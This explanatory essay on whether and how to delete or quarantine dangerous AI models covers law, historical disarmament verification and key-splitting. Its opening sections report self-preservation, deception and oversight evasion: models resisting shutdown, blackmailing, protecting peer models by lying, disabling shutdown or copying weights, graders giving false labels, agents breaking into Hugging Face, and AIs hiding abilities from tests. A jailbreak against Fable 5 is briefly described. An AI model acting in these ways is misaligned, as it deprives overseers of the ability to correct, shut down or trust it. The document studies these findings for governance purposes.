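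Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, 3.5%, followed by Claude Haiku 4.5 with 13.8%. According to Kutasov and colleagues, these are the only two Claude models on sale that Anthropic trained on scenarios resembling its blackmail test, some of which involved a threat of shutdown. Their low rates may partly reflect this practice. The high rates of other models may also be misleading, because a model in the role of a product may argue for that product as a salesman would, without any tendency to protect itself outside the role.

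In another experiment, Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. Three of the models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that this is weak evidence of a will to survive, because the models had been told to finish the problems. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. The resistance also disappeared when they told the models that the shutdown was to wipe them and replace them with something better, even though this should have made a model intent on survival resist.

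Models have also protected one another. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested eight models and found that all of them sometimes acted to save another model from shutdown, at rates of up to 99%. They gave false information, disabled the shutdown or tried to copy the other model's weights elsewhere. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) points out that companies have begun to use AI agents to supervise other agents, and that such a supervisor might overrate a poorly performing agent to save it. A company that decides to delete a model should therefore not rely on other models alone to delete it or to check that it has been deleted.

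All these experiments used invented situations. *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* (Krakovna, Lindner and Ho, 2026) tested Gemini models using real code from Google's alignment researchers and found that they did not scheme unprompted. The models sometimes schemed when their instructions gave them a hidden goal, or encouraged them to pursue goals or think about their own situation. The worst real incident so far, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, also had little to do with survival, as the agents responsible were mainly trying to score well on a test.

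### Offering models a deal

If a misaligned model does respond to incentives, a developer could offer it something better than storage. Redwood Research's proposal concerns early misaligned models, which are too weak to seize power and expect stronger models with different goals to replace them soon. The proposal defines these models as having no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. This makes q at most about 0.01 in the calculation above, so even a modest offer could be enough.

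The developer would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the model's interests. In return, the model would show how it can deceive its monitors, report security flaws it knows about and stop sabotaging safety research. The foundation would invest most of the money until people had better tools for judging whether the model had kept its side of the deal. This arrangement is meant to ease the commitment problem, but the model would have to trust the trustees more than the company.

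Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes a small deal that researchers have already tried. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic offered Claude Opus 3 up to $4,000 for causes of its choice if it openly objected to tasks that it would otherwise have lied to avoid. The model took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers paid. But the money changed its behaviour no more than an offer to take its objections to Fish, who is responsible for model welfare at Anthropic. Being able to object may have mattered more than the payment, and it costs a company much less.

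Häggström objects that nobody should build a model that has to be appeased, and this applies even more to deals than to storage. It is good advice for a company deciding what to train, but a company that discovers the fault after training already has the model and may have sold it to thousands of customers. A deal could then help the company get information, provided the company does not treat it as permission to train another model with the same fault.

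The model also has to believe the offer. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* notes that AIs are badly placed to judge what people tell them, because people control so much of what the AIs see. Researchers often lie to models, as they did in the blackmail test. If a model thinks a promise is genuine with probability b, cooperating is worth only b × s. With q at 5% and s at 20%, the model cooperates only if it thinks the promise has at least a 25% chance of being genuine. Some researchers have proposed that companies mark genuine offers with a tag that they never use falsely, and compensate models that they deceive in tests. This is sensible, but companies would have to use the tag honestly for years before models had much reason to trust it, and one company's misuse could destroy that trust for all of them.

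*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* adds that a company may have no authority to promise what a model wants, such as resources decades from now, and that people often cannot check whether the model is keeping its word. It recommends starting with exchanges that both sides can complete soon. For example, a company could pay a model to point out past sabotage that engineers can verify. Transformer warns that even this could backfire if a model learns to misbehave so that it can sell the evidence.

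More basically, today's models may have no lasting wish to survive. The usual argument for expecting such a wish is that a system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it keeps running. Thorstad replies that a system can have several goals, including respect for what people want, and that these may outweigh the advantages of staying on. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it has found in the street but drops it when told to.

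The experiments mostly support Thorstad for current models. A different name, a clearer instruction or more time to reason can greatly change how a model reacts to replacement. In the study by Migliarini and colleagues, one small model showed the bias in 85.6% of cases when it answered at once but in 41.6% when it reasoned first. A tendency that varies this much is a poor basis for a threat or a bargain, and better training has so far done more than either to reduce it. But a model with no lasting wish to survive can still do damage in a single conversation where it acts as if it had one. That is a good reason not to tell a running model with access to real systems that it is about to be deleted.

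### Why a developer might hide a dangerous model

A company that owns a dangerous model responds to incentives. Suppose a law required it to delete any model found to have a certain dangerous ability. The law would apply only to dangers that somebody reported, and the company would usually be the first to know about them.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI systems. In its mathematical model, tests stop revealing what an AI can do when people would use the results to decide whether to halt it. Concealment is then not evidence of bad aims, presumably because a well-meaning AI may have the same reason to hide its abilities. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports a related finding. Claude models asked to grade another model's behaviour often gave a false label when an accurate one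 would have helped to train away behaviour they approved of.

For a company, the calculation is mostly about money. Suppose a model cost $500 million to train and would be destroyed if the company reported that it was dangerous. If the company says nothing, it risks a fine. With a 10% chance that the authorities find out, the fine would have to be more than $5 billion to make reporting the cheaper choice. If a report led instead to a quarantine and review that cost the company $50 million in delayed sales, a fine of just over $500 million would be enough.

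A company can also avoid learning whether its model is dangerous, which is harder to punish than lying about it. If it never tests whether the model can help make biological weapons, it has nothing to report. American landowners did something similar under the Endangered Species Act, which can restrict logging where protected animals live. The economists Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael found in 2003 that forest owners in North Carolina were more likely to cut their trees, and cut them younger, the closer they were to colonies of the endangered red-cockaded woodpecker. The law gave them a reason to remove the habitat before the birds arrived.

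Companies sometimes disclose dangers voluntarily, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI's own rules still allowed it to release the model with stronger protections. It might have been slower to run the tests, or to announce the danger, if the results could have led to the model's destruction.

A law can reduce this problem by requiring the tests, making quarantine and review the first response to a report, and reserving the heaviest penalties for concealment. A company that reported a danger could then still hope to use the model, and would risk far more by hiding what it knew. Some abilities may be so dangerous that deletion has to be automatic. In those cases the government can't rely on the company's reports, and needs its own testers who can examine the model before the company decides what to say about it.

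## Who can order a model destroyed or preserved

The Roman Senate alone decided what would happen to Carthage, whereas several bodies have a say over a dangerous AI model. Only the company that made the model is clearly free to delete it just because it is dangerous. Regulators have made companies destroy models because the companies misused data, but no law in the United States or the European Union expressly lets an official order deletion because of what a model can do.

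| Who decides | What they can do today | On what grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Anything, including deletion, unless it has a duty to keep evidence | Its own judgement |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Have a model deleted, so far through settlements | The company obtained or used data unlawfully |
| US courts | Order deletion, or order a company to keep evidence | Copyright and other claims; pending lawsuits |
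| European Commission | Have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | Breach of the AI Act, or a serious risk |
| EU data-protection authorities | Order a model erased | The company processed personal data unlawfully |
| California | Demand disclosures and seek fines | Breach of the state's AI law |
| US Commerce Department | Forbid foreign access without a licence | National security |

### What developers have promised

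The leading developers publish frameworks for handling dangerous models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that these include commitments to stop releasing or developing a model if a dangerous ability appears before the safeguards are ready, but it does not list deletion among the common elements.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake who can appoint a majority of the board. The board and the Trust must approve the decision if the case for going ahead is largely that other companies' models are dangerous anyway.

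Anthropic promises to delay a model that could automate AI research if the company is clearly ahead of everyone else and cannot yet make a strong case that the model is safe. It also promises a delay if all its competitors have strong safety measures and it has not matched them. Otherwise, it says only that it would strongly consider a pause.

Anthropic used to promise more. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it originally committed to pausing whenever it could not put the required protections in place. From October 2024, the policy also committed it to deleting the weights of any dangerous model it could not secure even with temporary measures. Anthropic dropped the deletion commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. For nearly four months before that, it had both this commitment and a promise to keep the weights of every model it released.

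Anthropic justified the rewrite by arguing that if one developer pauses while the rest carry on, the least careful companies set the pace. That is a serious argument against a company pausing on its own, but a poor one for keeping weights it can't protect, since one of those less careful developers may well steal them.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework gives the decision to the chief executive or someone the chief executive appoints. A staff group advises, and a board committee can overrule the decision. If a model reached the "critical" level, OpenAI would halt the model's development until it had worked out what safeguards that level needed. Google DeepMind's revised 2025 Frontier Safety Framework matches levels of dangerous ability with levels of security for the weights, and internal councils review the safety case before a release. Neither framework has a rule about when to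 delete a model.

These promises are also easy to change. Anthropic issued five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between February and July 2026, each with its board's approval. California law now requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish under it, but Anthropic keeps a separate document for that purpose and describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. So a court would probably have little to enforce if the company broke a promise that appears only in that policy.

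### Deleting models built on wrongly obtained data

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, first required a company to destroy its models in 2019. Cambridge Analytica had collected data on tens of millions of Facebook users under false pretences and used it to train software that targeted advertisements. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, follows the idea through later cases:

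- Everalbum, a photo storage company, trained face recognition on its customers' pictures and misled them about how far they could prevent this. It also kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. In 2021 the FTC made it delete the photos and the models.
- WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo gathered children's information through a weight-loss app in breach of a children's privacy law. They had to delete what they had built with it under a 2022 settlement.
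- Rite Aid, a chain of pharmacies, used face recognition that wrongly identified customers as criminals. In 2024 it had to delete the customers' images and any models derived from them.

Deleting only the data would have let these companies keep most of what they had gained. A model retains what it learned after its training data is gone, and it can still be used to guess people's health or religion, even for people who were never in the data. A fine could also remove the profit, but officials find it hard to calculate the right amount, and the company may keep using the model after paying.

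The orders usually cover every model developed "in whole or in part" with the unlawful data, which would include checkpoints and probably later models trained from them. Wilf-Townsend calls this a "no bad bytes" rule and thinks it could lead to wildly disproportionate penalties. His example is Shakespeare's complete works, which come to about 1.18 million tokens, or 0.000009% of the 13 trillion on which OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4. If using them had been illegal, the rule would require OpenAI to destroy the whole model, although almost all of its value came from other material. Anyone with a small claim could then threaten a company with the loss of its most valuable asset.

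Wilf-Townsend accepts that the FTC's orders so far were plausibly proportionate, because the companies had built fairly specialised models largely from the disputed data. For other cases, he wants judges to consider how blameworthy the company was, how much deletion would hurt each side and the public, and whether something milder would work. This is sensible and close to what American judges already do when deciding whether to grant a permanent injunction. But when he wrote, no court had ruled on when deletion is appropriate, and no statute dealt with it specifically. The FTC had relied on its general powers and on companies' willingness to settle.

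The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 over the use of its articles and asked the court to order the destruction of all GPT models trained on them. American copyright law allows a judge to order the destruction of things used to make illegal copies, but does not require it. The case, which was still going on in November 2026, may be the largest test of a court's power to order a model destroyed.

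EU data-protection authorities can order something similar. In December 2024, the board that coordinates them advised that an authority could order a whole model erased if the developer had trained it on unlawfully processed personal data. The authority would first have to consider whether a milder measure was enough, so the European version already includes much of what Wilf-Townsend wants.

All these powers depend on how a company got its data, which has very little to do with how dangerous the model is. They can't be used to delete a model that can break into hospitals if its developer had a right to all the data it used, but they may be used to delete a harmless app that sorts holiday photos if its developer obtained its training photos improperly. Rite Aid comes closest to a case about danger, because the FTC objected to what the system did to customers, but even there the order identified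 the models to delete by the pictures they came from. The FTC might argue that keeping a dangerous model without proper security is an unfair business practice, but this would be a new use of its powers, and a company with a $500 million model would surely fight it in court.

### Laws that address danger directly

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. A company that ignores such a request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

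The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, which are products built on models. Withdrawal stops further supply, and recall aims to get a product back from its users or to disable it. Neither requires the developer to erase its own copy. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, so the Commission probably could not have used Article 93 against a prototype like OpenAI's Internal Model 1.

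California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mostly on disclosure. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report on powerful new models before releasing them, as eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* explains. They must also tell the state about critical incidents, such as a leak of weights, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the matter is urgent. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers storing a model as well as using it, and Anthropic (2026) recommends a similar definition for a federal law. California's legislators therefore recognised that a stored model can be dangerous, but they gave no one the power to order its deletion. An early draft of a previous bill, SB 1047, would have let courts order deletion. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a later version in 2024.

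California's SB 53 requires a company that redacts part of a document it publishes under the law to keep the full text for five years. The legislature's original version of New York's RAISE Act would have required developers to keep their safety plans and test records for as long as they used a model and for five years afterward. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after the legislature agreed to bring it closer to SB 53, and it takes effect in January 2027. Neither law requires a company to keep a model's weights. SB 53 would not stop a company from reporting an incident and deleting the model responsible the next day, which would leave the state with only the company's account of what the model was like.

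### The export order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government used a national-security power to take a frontier model away from its users. Anthropic had released two versions of the model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was only for selected organisations that defend computer systems. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company by letter to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it shut off both versions for everyone.

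The two sides disagree about how serious the danger was. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards, and used it to get Fable to point out software flaws. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said this gave users something close to a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that the jailbreak had produced one demonstration of an attack, and that every other model Anthropic tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the claim is specific enough for others to check.

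The letter's legal basis was thin. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that the department can impose a licence requirement immediately by writing privately to a company. It had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before. The rules would best fit a model's weights, which are the technology itself, but customers never receive them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The government could answer that foreign users can distil a model through ordinary access. The letter also cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but the letter's restrictions applied to foreigners of every nationality.

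On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) described the result as a fragile truce. Fable returned on 1 July, after 19 days. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped more harmless requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing.

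The order probably did little to stop others from getting the same ability. Bruce Schneier, a security researcher quoted in *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What*, expected other models to match Fable within months. The order may even have slowed the repair. Rozenshtein notes that such an order can lock out the foreign researchers a company needs to fix the problem. The government also got some of what it wanted without an order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners.

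Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a congressional committee that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). The lack of review is tolerable for a withdrawal, because the government could reverse its decision when it learned more. A deletion order issued the same way would have been much worse, because nobody could have undone it, just as Washington could not undo the destruction of Japan's cyclotrons.

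No American court has decided whether the government could order a company to destroy a model for national security. The government has destroyed private property in wartime. In December 1941 the US Army blew up oil depots in Manila so that the approaching Japanese could not use them, and in 1952 the Supreme Court held that the government did not have to compensate the owners. In peacetime, a company could argue much more strongly that the government needed a clear law authorizing the destruction and had to pay for the model.

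### Blocking a model before it exists

Dario Amodei had asked for a law broadly like this a few days before the Commerce Department's letter arrived. He wanted the government to be able to block the release of a model that outside testers had found unacceptably risky, with safeguards against political favouritism. In November 2026, he proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the government should also be able to block risky training. Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would let the leading companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

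Sacks has a point, because rich companies can satisfy a licensing system more easily than new ones can. But the power to block training has advantages over the power to delete a model. The company has not yet spent most of the money, so it has less reason to hide what it knows, and there are no weights to steal or guard. However, officials would have to judge a model that nobody can test. OpenAI discovered what was wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra only after training it. A government that can block training will therefore still need rules for dangerous models it did not foresee.

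### When a company must keep the evidence

A developer that wants to delete a model may not be allowed to. In the United States, a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must keep relevant evidence. If the company fails to take reasonable steps and loses electronic evidence for good, a judge can order whatever is needed to make up for the harm to the other side. If it meant to deprive the other side of the evidence, the judge can tell the jury to assume that the evidence was unfavourable, or decide the case against the company. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime that carries up to 20 years in prison, even if the investigation has not yet begun.

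A model's weights can be important evidence in a dispute about what the model did or would do. Hugging Face could sue over the July break-in, and federal investigators could treat it as a computer crime. So OpenAI probably had a duty to preserve Internal Model 1 starting no later than 20 July, when it connected its agents with the attack. If OpenAI had deleted the model that week, a judge might have suspected a cover-up, even if the public thought the deletion was responsible.

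The *New York Times* case shows how far such a duty can extend. In May 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to keep records of ChatGPT's answers that it would otherwise have deleted, including those from conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that this violated its users' privacy, but it had to keep saving new records until September. The newspaper wants the GPT models destroyed if it wins, but until then the models may be useful evidence of how much of its journalism they can reproduce.

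When the two duties conflict, the duty to preserve usually prevails for as long as the case lasts:

- A company's own policy or promise to delete a model is no excuse for destroying evidence.
- The FTC's deletion orders commonly let a company keep material that it needs to preserve for a lawsuit or that another agency has asked for.
- European data-protection law has an exception to the right to erasure for data that somebody needs for a legal claim.
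- If one court orders deletion and another orders preservation, the company can't choose between them. It has to ask one of the judges to change the order, and should quarantine the model in the meantime.

This is the right approach, because a judge who postpones a deletion can still allow it later. But a lawsuit can last a long time, and the model remains worth stealing. In the earlier example, where the harm from a theft halved every year, 87.5% of the total expected loss fell in the first three years. The *New York Times* case has already lasted almost that long. A company that has to keep a very dangerous model for a lawsuit should therefore ask the judge to let both sides run their tests early, under guard, and to allow deletion once they have saved the results.

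A company with intruders in its network may not have time to ask permission before deleting a model. It can delete the copies the intruders can reach and keep one offline, which protects the model from theft and preserves the evidence. If that is too risky, it should save the logs, write down its reasons and delete every copy. In civil cases, the harshest penalties for destroying evidence require an intention to deprive the other side of it, so a company that can prove it was stopping a theft should escape them. But a company with something to hide would make the same claim, so any company in this position should have an outsider confirm the emergency before it deletes the last copy.

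## Carrying out the decision and proving it was done

Once a company has decided whether to destroy or keep a dangerous model, and has the right to do so, its engineers have to find every copy of the weights and erase it or lock it away. The company also needs evidence that would convince skeptics that it has done this.

### Finding every copy

To delete a model, a company should take these steps:

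1. Check that no court or investigator needs the weights, and save the records that have to outlast them.
2. Stop automatic backups and anything else that makes new copies.
3. List every copy, including checkpoints and altered versions.
4. Have an outside witness confirm that the listed files really are the model.
5. Destroy the encryption keys, then erase or destroy the disks.
6. Have the witness sign a record for each disk and key.
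7. Search again a few weeks later.

Making the list is the hardest part, because each place that might hold a copy needs its own kind of search.

| Where copies may be | How to look for them | What the search can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Servers that answer requests | Check deployment records and scan every machine | Machines that were away for repair |
| Backups | Check backup schedules and count the tapes | Old tapes in outside storage |
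| Partners' clouds | Check contracts and transfer logs | The partner's own backups |
| Staff machines | Scan them and ask the staff | Personal disks |
| Fine-tuned versions | Check training records | Experiments that nobody recorded |

Fine-tuned versions are copies that have had extra training for a particular job. They are easy to overlook because engineers usually search for a file by its hash, a short code computed from the contents. The hash identifies an exact copy even if somebody has renamed it, but changing a single weight changes the hash. So does compressing the model, for example from a terabyte at eight bits per weight to half a terabyte at four bits, usually with little loss of ability. A company should therefore also examine every very large file, whatever its hash. OpenAI found one more checkpoint from Internal Model 1's family six days after locking down the weights it knew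 about.

Two teams that search separately can estimate how many copies both have missed, with a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose one team finds 40 copies, the other finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The second team found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all copies, there are 30 / 0.6 = 50 in total. The two lists together contain 46, so about four copies are still missing. The estimate will be too low if both teams relied on the same records or if somebody hid a copy.

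### Erasing the data

The usual American guidance on erasing data comes from NIST, a government standards agency. The July 2025 draft of the current edition, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), defines success as making data infeasible to recover "for a given level of effort". A company that fears a hostile government should therefore use methods that would defeat a well-equipped laboratory.

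Overwriting the file does not meet that standard. A drive that offers its user 900 gigabytes may hold 1,024, and old data can survive in the spare space, where ordinary commands can't reach it. Some organisations used to overwrite disks as many as 39 times, but Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against this. Shooting a hole through a disk can also leave readable pieces. They advise against shredding too, except for the least sensitive data, so the remaining options for anything more sensitive are to burn, melt or otherwise disintegrate the disk.

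A company can erase an encrypted file much faster by destroying its key. A typical key is only 32 bytes long, but without it a terabyte of encrypted weights is useless. This takes a fraction of a second, and for data in somebody else's cloud it may be the only practical method, since the company can't get at the disks. It has several weak points, however:

- It does nothing about unencrypted copies. If the weights were on a disk before the company turned encryption on, traces of them may remain there.
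- Every copy of the key has to go, including those in backups and those that a third party holds for safekeeping.
- The encrypted file still exists, so anyone who has it can try again if a flaw turns up in the encryption.

The final edition of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* clarifies when an organisation may rely on encryption keys managed outside the storage device. This matters for cloud storage, because if the cloud provider manages the key, the company has to take the provider's word that the key has been destroyed. For a dangerous model, the company should manage the key itself and also destroy any disks it can reach.

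An encrypted file looks like random numbers, so a dishonest company could burn a disk full of random numbers and keep the model. Before the company burns the disk, the witness should decrypt the file on an isolated machine, compute its hash and compare it with the one recorded when the company first tested the model.

Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend a certificate for each disk, recording its serial number, the method and tool used, and the name and signature of whoever checked the result. But they point out that if an organisation has lost track of some disks, its certificates show only that it erased particular ones. Their guidance assumes that the organisation knows where its sensitive data is, which is a large assumption for a model that engineers have been copying for months.

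### Iraq's missing records

Iraq's experience in the 1990s shows how hard it is to prove that something no longer exists. After the Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles under international supervision. Iraq declared 48 missiles in 1991. In March 1992 it admitted that it had owned 85 more, and said it had secretly destroyed them the previous summer.

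Iraq had destroyed the weapons in secret to hide that it had ever had them, so it kept no record of the work. In a 1997 letter quoted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008), Iraq explained that "it was not foreseen that Iraq needed to prove the destruction to anybody". It made matters worse by giving false details. It said it had destroyed 15 missile warheads at a site called Nibai on 9 July 1991, but an aerial photograph from that day showed no warheads there and no sign of destruction. It also gave the wrong date for the destruction of some launchers and coached its staff for years to support the story.

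Inspectors then had to dig up fragments in the desert. Their results, which UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006) sets out, depended a good deal on what they were trying to count. (UNMOVIC was the second of the two UN inspection bodies.)

| What the inspectors tried to account for | How far they got |
|---|---|
| Imported Scud missiles | 817 of 819 by 1997 |
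| Bombs that Iraq said it had filled with biological agents and destroyed | 128 of 157 by March 2003 |
| Cultures grown from imported bacteria | No complete count possible |

The supplier still had a list of the missiles' serial numbers. UNMOVIC considered it virtually impossible to account for every bacterial culture, because the bacteria could multiply from a single vial. Model weights are much more like the bacteria, since a single copy can be used to make more.

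On 6 March 2003, UNMOVIC's inspectors completed the 173-page *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003). Two weeks later an American-led coalition invaded Iraq, arguing that Iraq still had banned weapons. The coalition's later search found no stockpiles. Iraq appears to have destroyed most of what it had denied owning, but by the time of the invasion few people believed it. Better records of the destruction might not have prevented the war, since the American and British governments had other reasons for it, but they would have made one of the main arguments for it much harder to defend.

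### How South Africa convinced the inspectors

South Africa also destroyed its weapons before any inspector saw them. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and on 24 March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk announced that the country had dismantled six nuclear bombs (Pabian 1995, *South Africa's Nuclear Weapon Program*). According to *South Africa* (1993), a report written that month, the government said it had destroyed all the components of the programme, including the drawings and computer software.

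The IAEA therefore had to reconstruct the programme's history. Its inspectors had been checking South Africa's nuclear material since November 1991, according to *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995), a paper by three current and former agency officials. The inspectors compared the material with the operating and accounting records of the plants, including plants that had closed. After de Klerk's announcement, von Baeckmann and colleagues write, the agency added nuclear weapons experts to the team and asked it to assess the former weapons programme as well. In 1995 the agency said it was satisfied that South Africa had accounted for its nuclear material and ended the programme, according to South African History Online's *SA signs Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*.

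Unlike Iraq, South Africa had kept records of how much enriched uranium it had produced, and it still had the uranium from its bombs, which inspectors could measure and compare with those records. De Klerk had also appointed a retired professor, Wynand Mouton, to audit the dismantling. South Africa's openness helped too. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* contrasts Iraq with South Africa and Libya, which admitted their past programmes and invited inspectors in. If South Africa had spent four years denying that it had ever built a bomb, the same records would probably have looked like forgeries.

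A company with a dangerous model should destroy the model but keep a record of it and its destruction. The record should include the list of copies, their hashes, the access logs, the test results and the witness's certificates. It can leave out information that would help somebody rebuild the model, just as South Africa could destroy its bomb designs and still account for its uranium. Some records are both useful as evidence and dangerous. For example, transcripts of a model breaking into a computer network show why the company deleted it, but others may learn the method from them, so the company should keep the transcripts and restrict access to them.

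### Why nobody can prove that no copy remains

Even perfect records cannot prove that every copy of a model is gone. Removing uranium from a plant leaves less behind, so inspectors can notice the loss, but copying a file leaves the original unchanged. The only trace may be a line in a log, which an intruder can alter. A company that has hidden a copy in a safe can show a witness the same evidence as a company that has erased them all.

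Researchers have found ways to prove narrower claims. In 2010 Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed a test that shows a particular device has been wiped. The examiner sends the device enough random data to fill its whole memory, and the device must reply with a code that it can compute only if it has stored all of that data. If the examiner knows how much memory the device has, and the device gets no outside help, it has no room left for anything else. An inspector could use this kind of test on an isolated server, but it would not detect copies stored elsewhere.

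Quantum physics allows a stronger proof. In 2020 Anne Broadbent and Rabib Islam described a way to encrypt a message using quantum particles, which nobody can copy perfectly. Someone who holds the encrypted message can destroy it by measuring the particles, and the results of the measurement prove that they did. After that, nobody can read the message, even with the key. But the proof works only if the holder did not have the key before destroying the message. The method might one day suit a custodian who stores an encrypted model and has never had the key, but it can't help the company that trained the model, which has had the weights in readable form from the start. It would also need equipment that could preserve quantum states for as long as the custodian held the model.

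For now, outsiders who want more than the company's word could watch for signs that the model is still in use. In Iraq, continuous monitoring worked better than searching for proof. According to UNMOVIC, the inspection system halted banned missile projects that Iraq had hidden in 1992 and 1993, and Iraq resumed such work only while the inspectors were away, between 1999 and 2002. Inspectors of an AI company could monitor its computers for large unexplained workloads. They would probably notice thousands of instances of a supposedly deleted model, but could easily miss a single instance on a few chips.

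### Keeping a model in quarantine

A quarantine needs as much care as a deletion, and the care has to continue for as long as the model exists. The company should:

- put one encrypted copy, or two in case a disk fails, on machines with no network connection, and delete all the others by the steps above
- split the key among several people, so that nobody can open the store alone
- write down which uses it will permit, who may carry them out and when each should be finished
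- record every opening of the store in a log that the people using the model cannot edit
- set a date for deciding again whether to keep the model or delete it

The list of uses should name particular experiments, such as "test two deception detectors on 500 recorded tasks, by 1 March", so that the guards know when to refuse. An entry like "safety research" would permit almost anything. The review should take place on the set date or when the last experiment ends, whichever is sooner. As the smallpox reviews showed, the model should then be deleted unless somebody makes a new case for keeping it or the law requires keeping it.

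### Splitting the key among five people

In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published what is now the standard way to split a key. His method can divide a key among five people so that any three can recover it together, but any two learn nothing about it. A real key is a number with about 77 digits, but a small number is enough to show how the method works.

Suppose the key is 42. The company picks two random numbers, say 7 and 3, and puts all three into a formula:

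f(x) = 42 + 7x + 3x²

The company works out f(1) to f(5), divides each result by 101 and keeps only the remainder. Each holder gets one of the five remainders as a share. The company then destroys the formula and its own copy of the key.

| Holder | f(x) | Share (remainder after dividing by 101) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 52 |
| 2 | 68 | 68 |
| 3 | 90 | 90 |
| 4 | 118 | 17 |
| 5 | 152 | 51 |

Three points are enough to fix a curve of this kind, so any three holders can work out where it starts, at f(0), which is the key. For holders 1, 2 and 3 the calculation is:

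3 × 52 − 3 × 68 + 90 = 42

Other groups of three use different multipliers and get the same answer. Holders 1 and 2 alone can't narrow the key down at all, because for every possible key from 0 to 100, exactly one formula of this type would have given them 52 and 68.

If two holders lose their shares, the other three can still open the store, but only if they all agree. If a third share is lost, nobody can ever open it, and the company has deleted the model by accident. Any three holders can also conspire to open it without telling the other two.

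The company can choose a number other than three. The table assumes that each holder independently has a 5% chance of losing a share in a given year and a 5% chance of being willing to conspire.

| Shares needed to open the store | Chance that too few shares survive | Chance that enough holders conspire |
|---|---|---|
| 1, with a single holder | 5% | 5% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
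| 4 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |

Requiring three of five is a reasonable compromise when theft and accidental deletion would be about equally bad. If theft would be far worse, the company should require four and accept a greater risk of losing the model.

The scheme's weak point is its assumption that the key holders are independent. If all five work for the company, the chief executive can order three of them to open the store, and splitting the key gives outsiders no protection. The company would do better to keep two shares and give one each to an outside testing organisation, a law firm and a public body. It would then need at least one outsider's consent. The three outsiders could recover the key without the company, but they would still need the encrypted file, which the company should keep in its own building.

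Splitting the key also lets the company delete the model in front of witnesses. Once any three holders destroy their shares, the remaining two are useless, as long as nobody kept a copy of a destroyed share. For the same reason, three careless or hostile holders could destroy a model that a court wanted kept.

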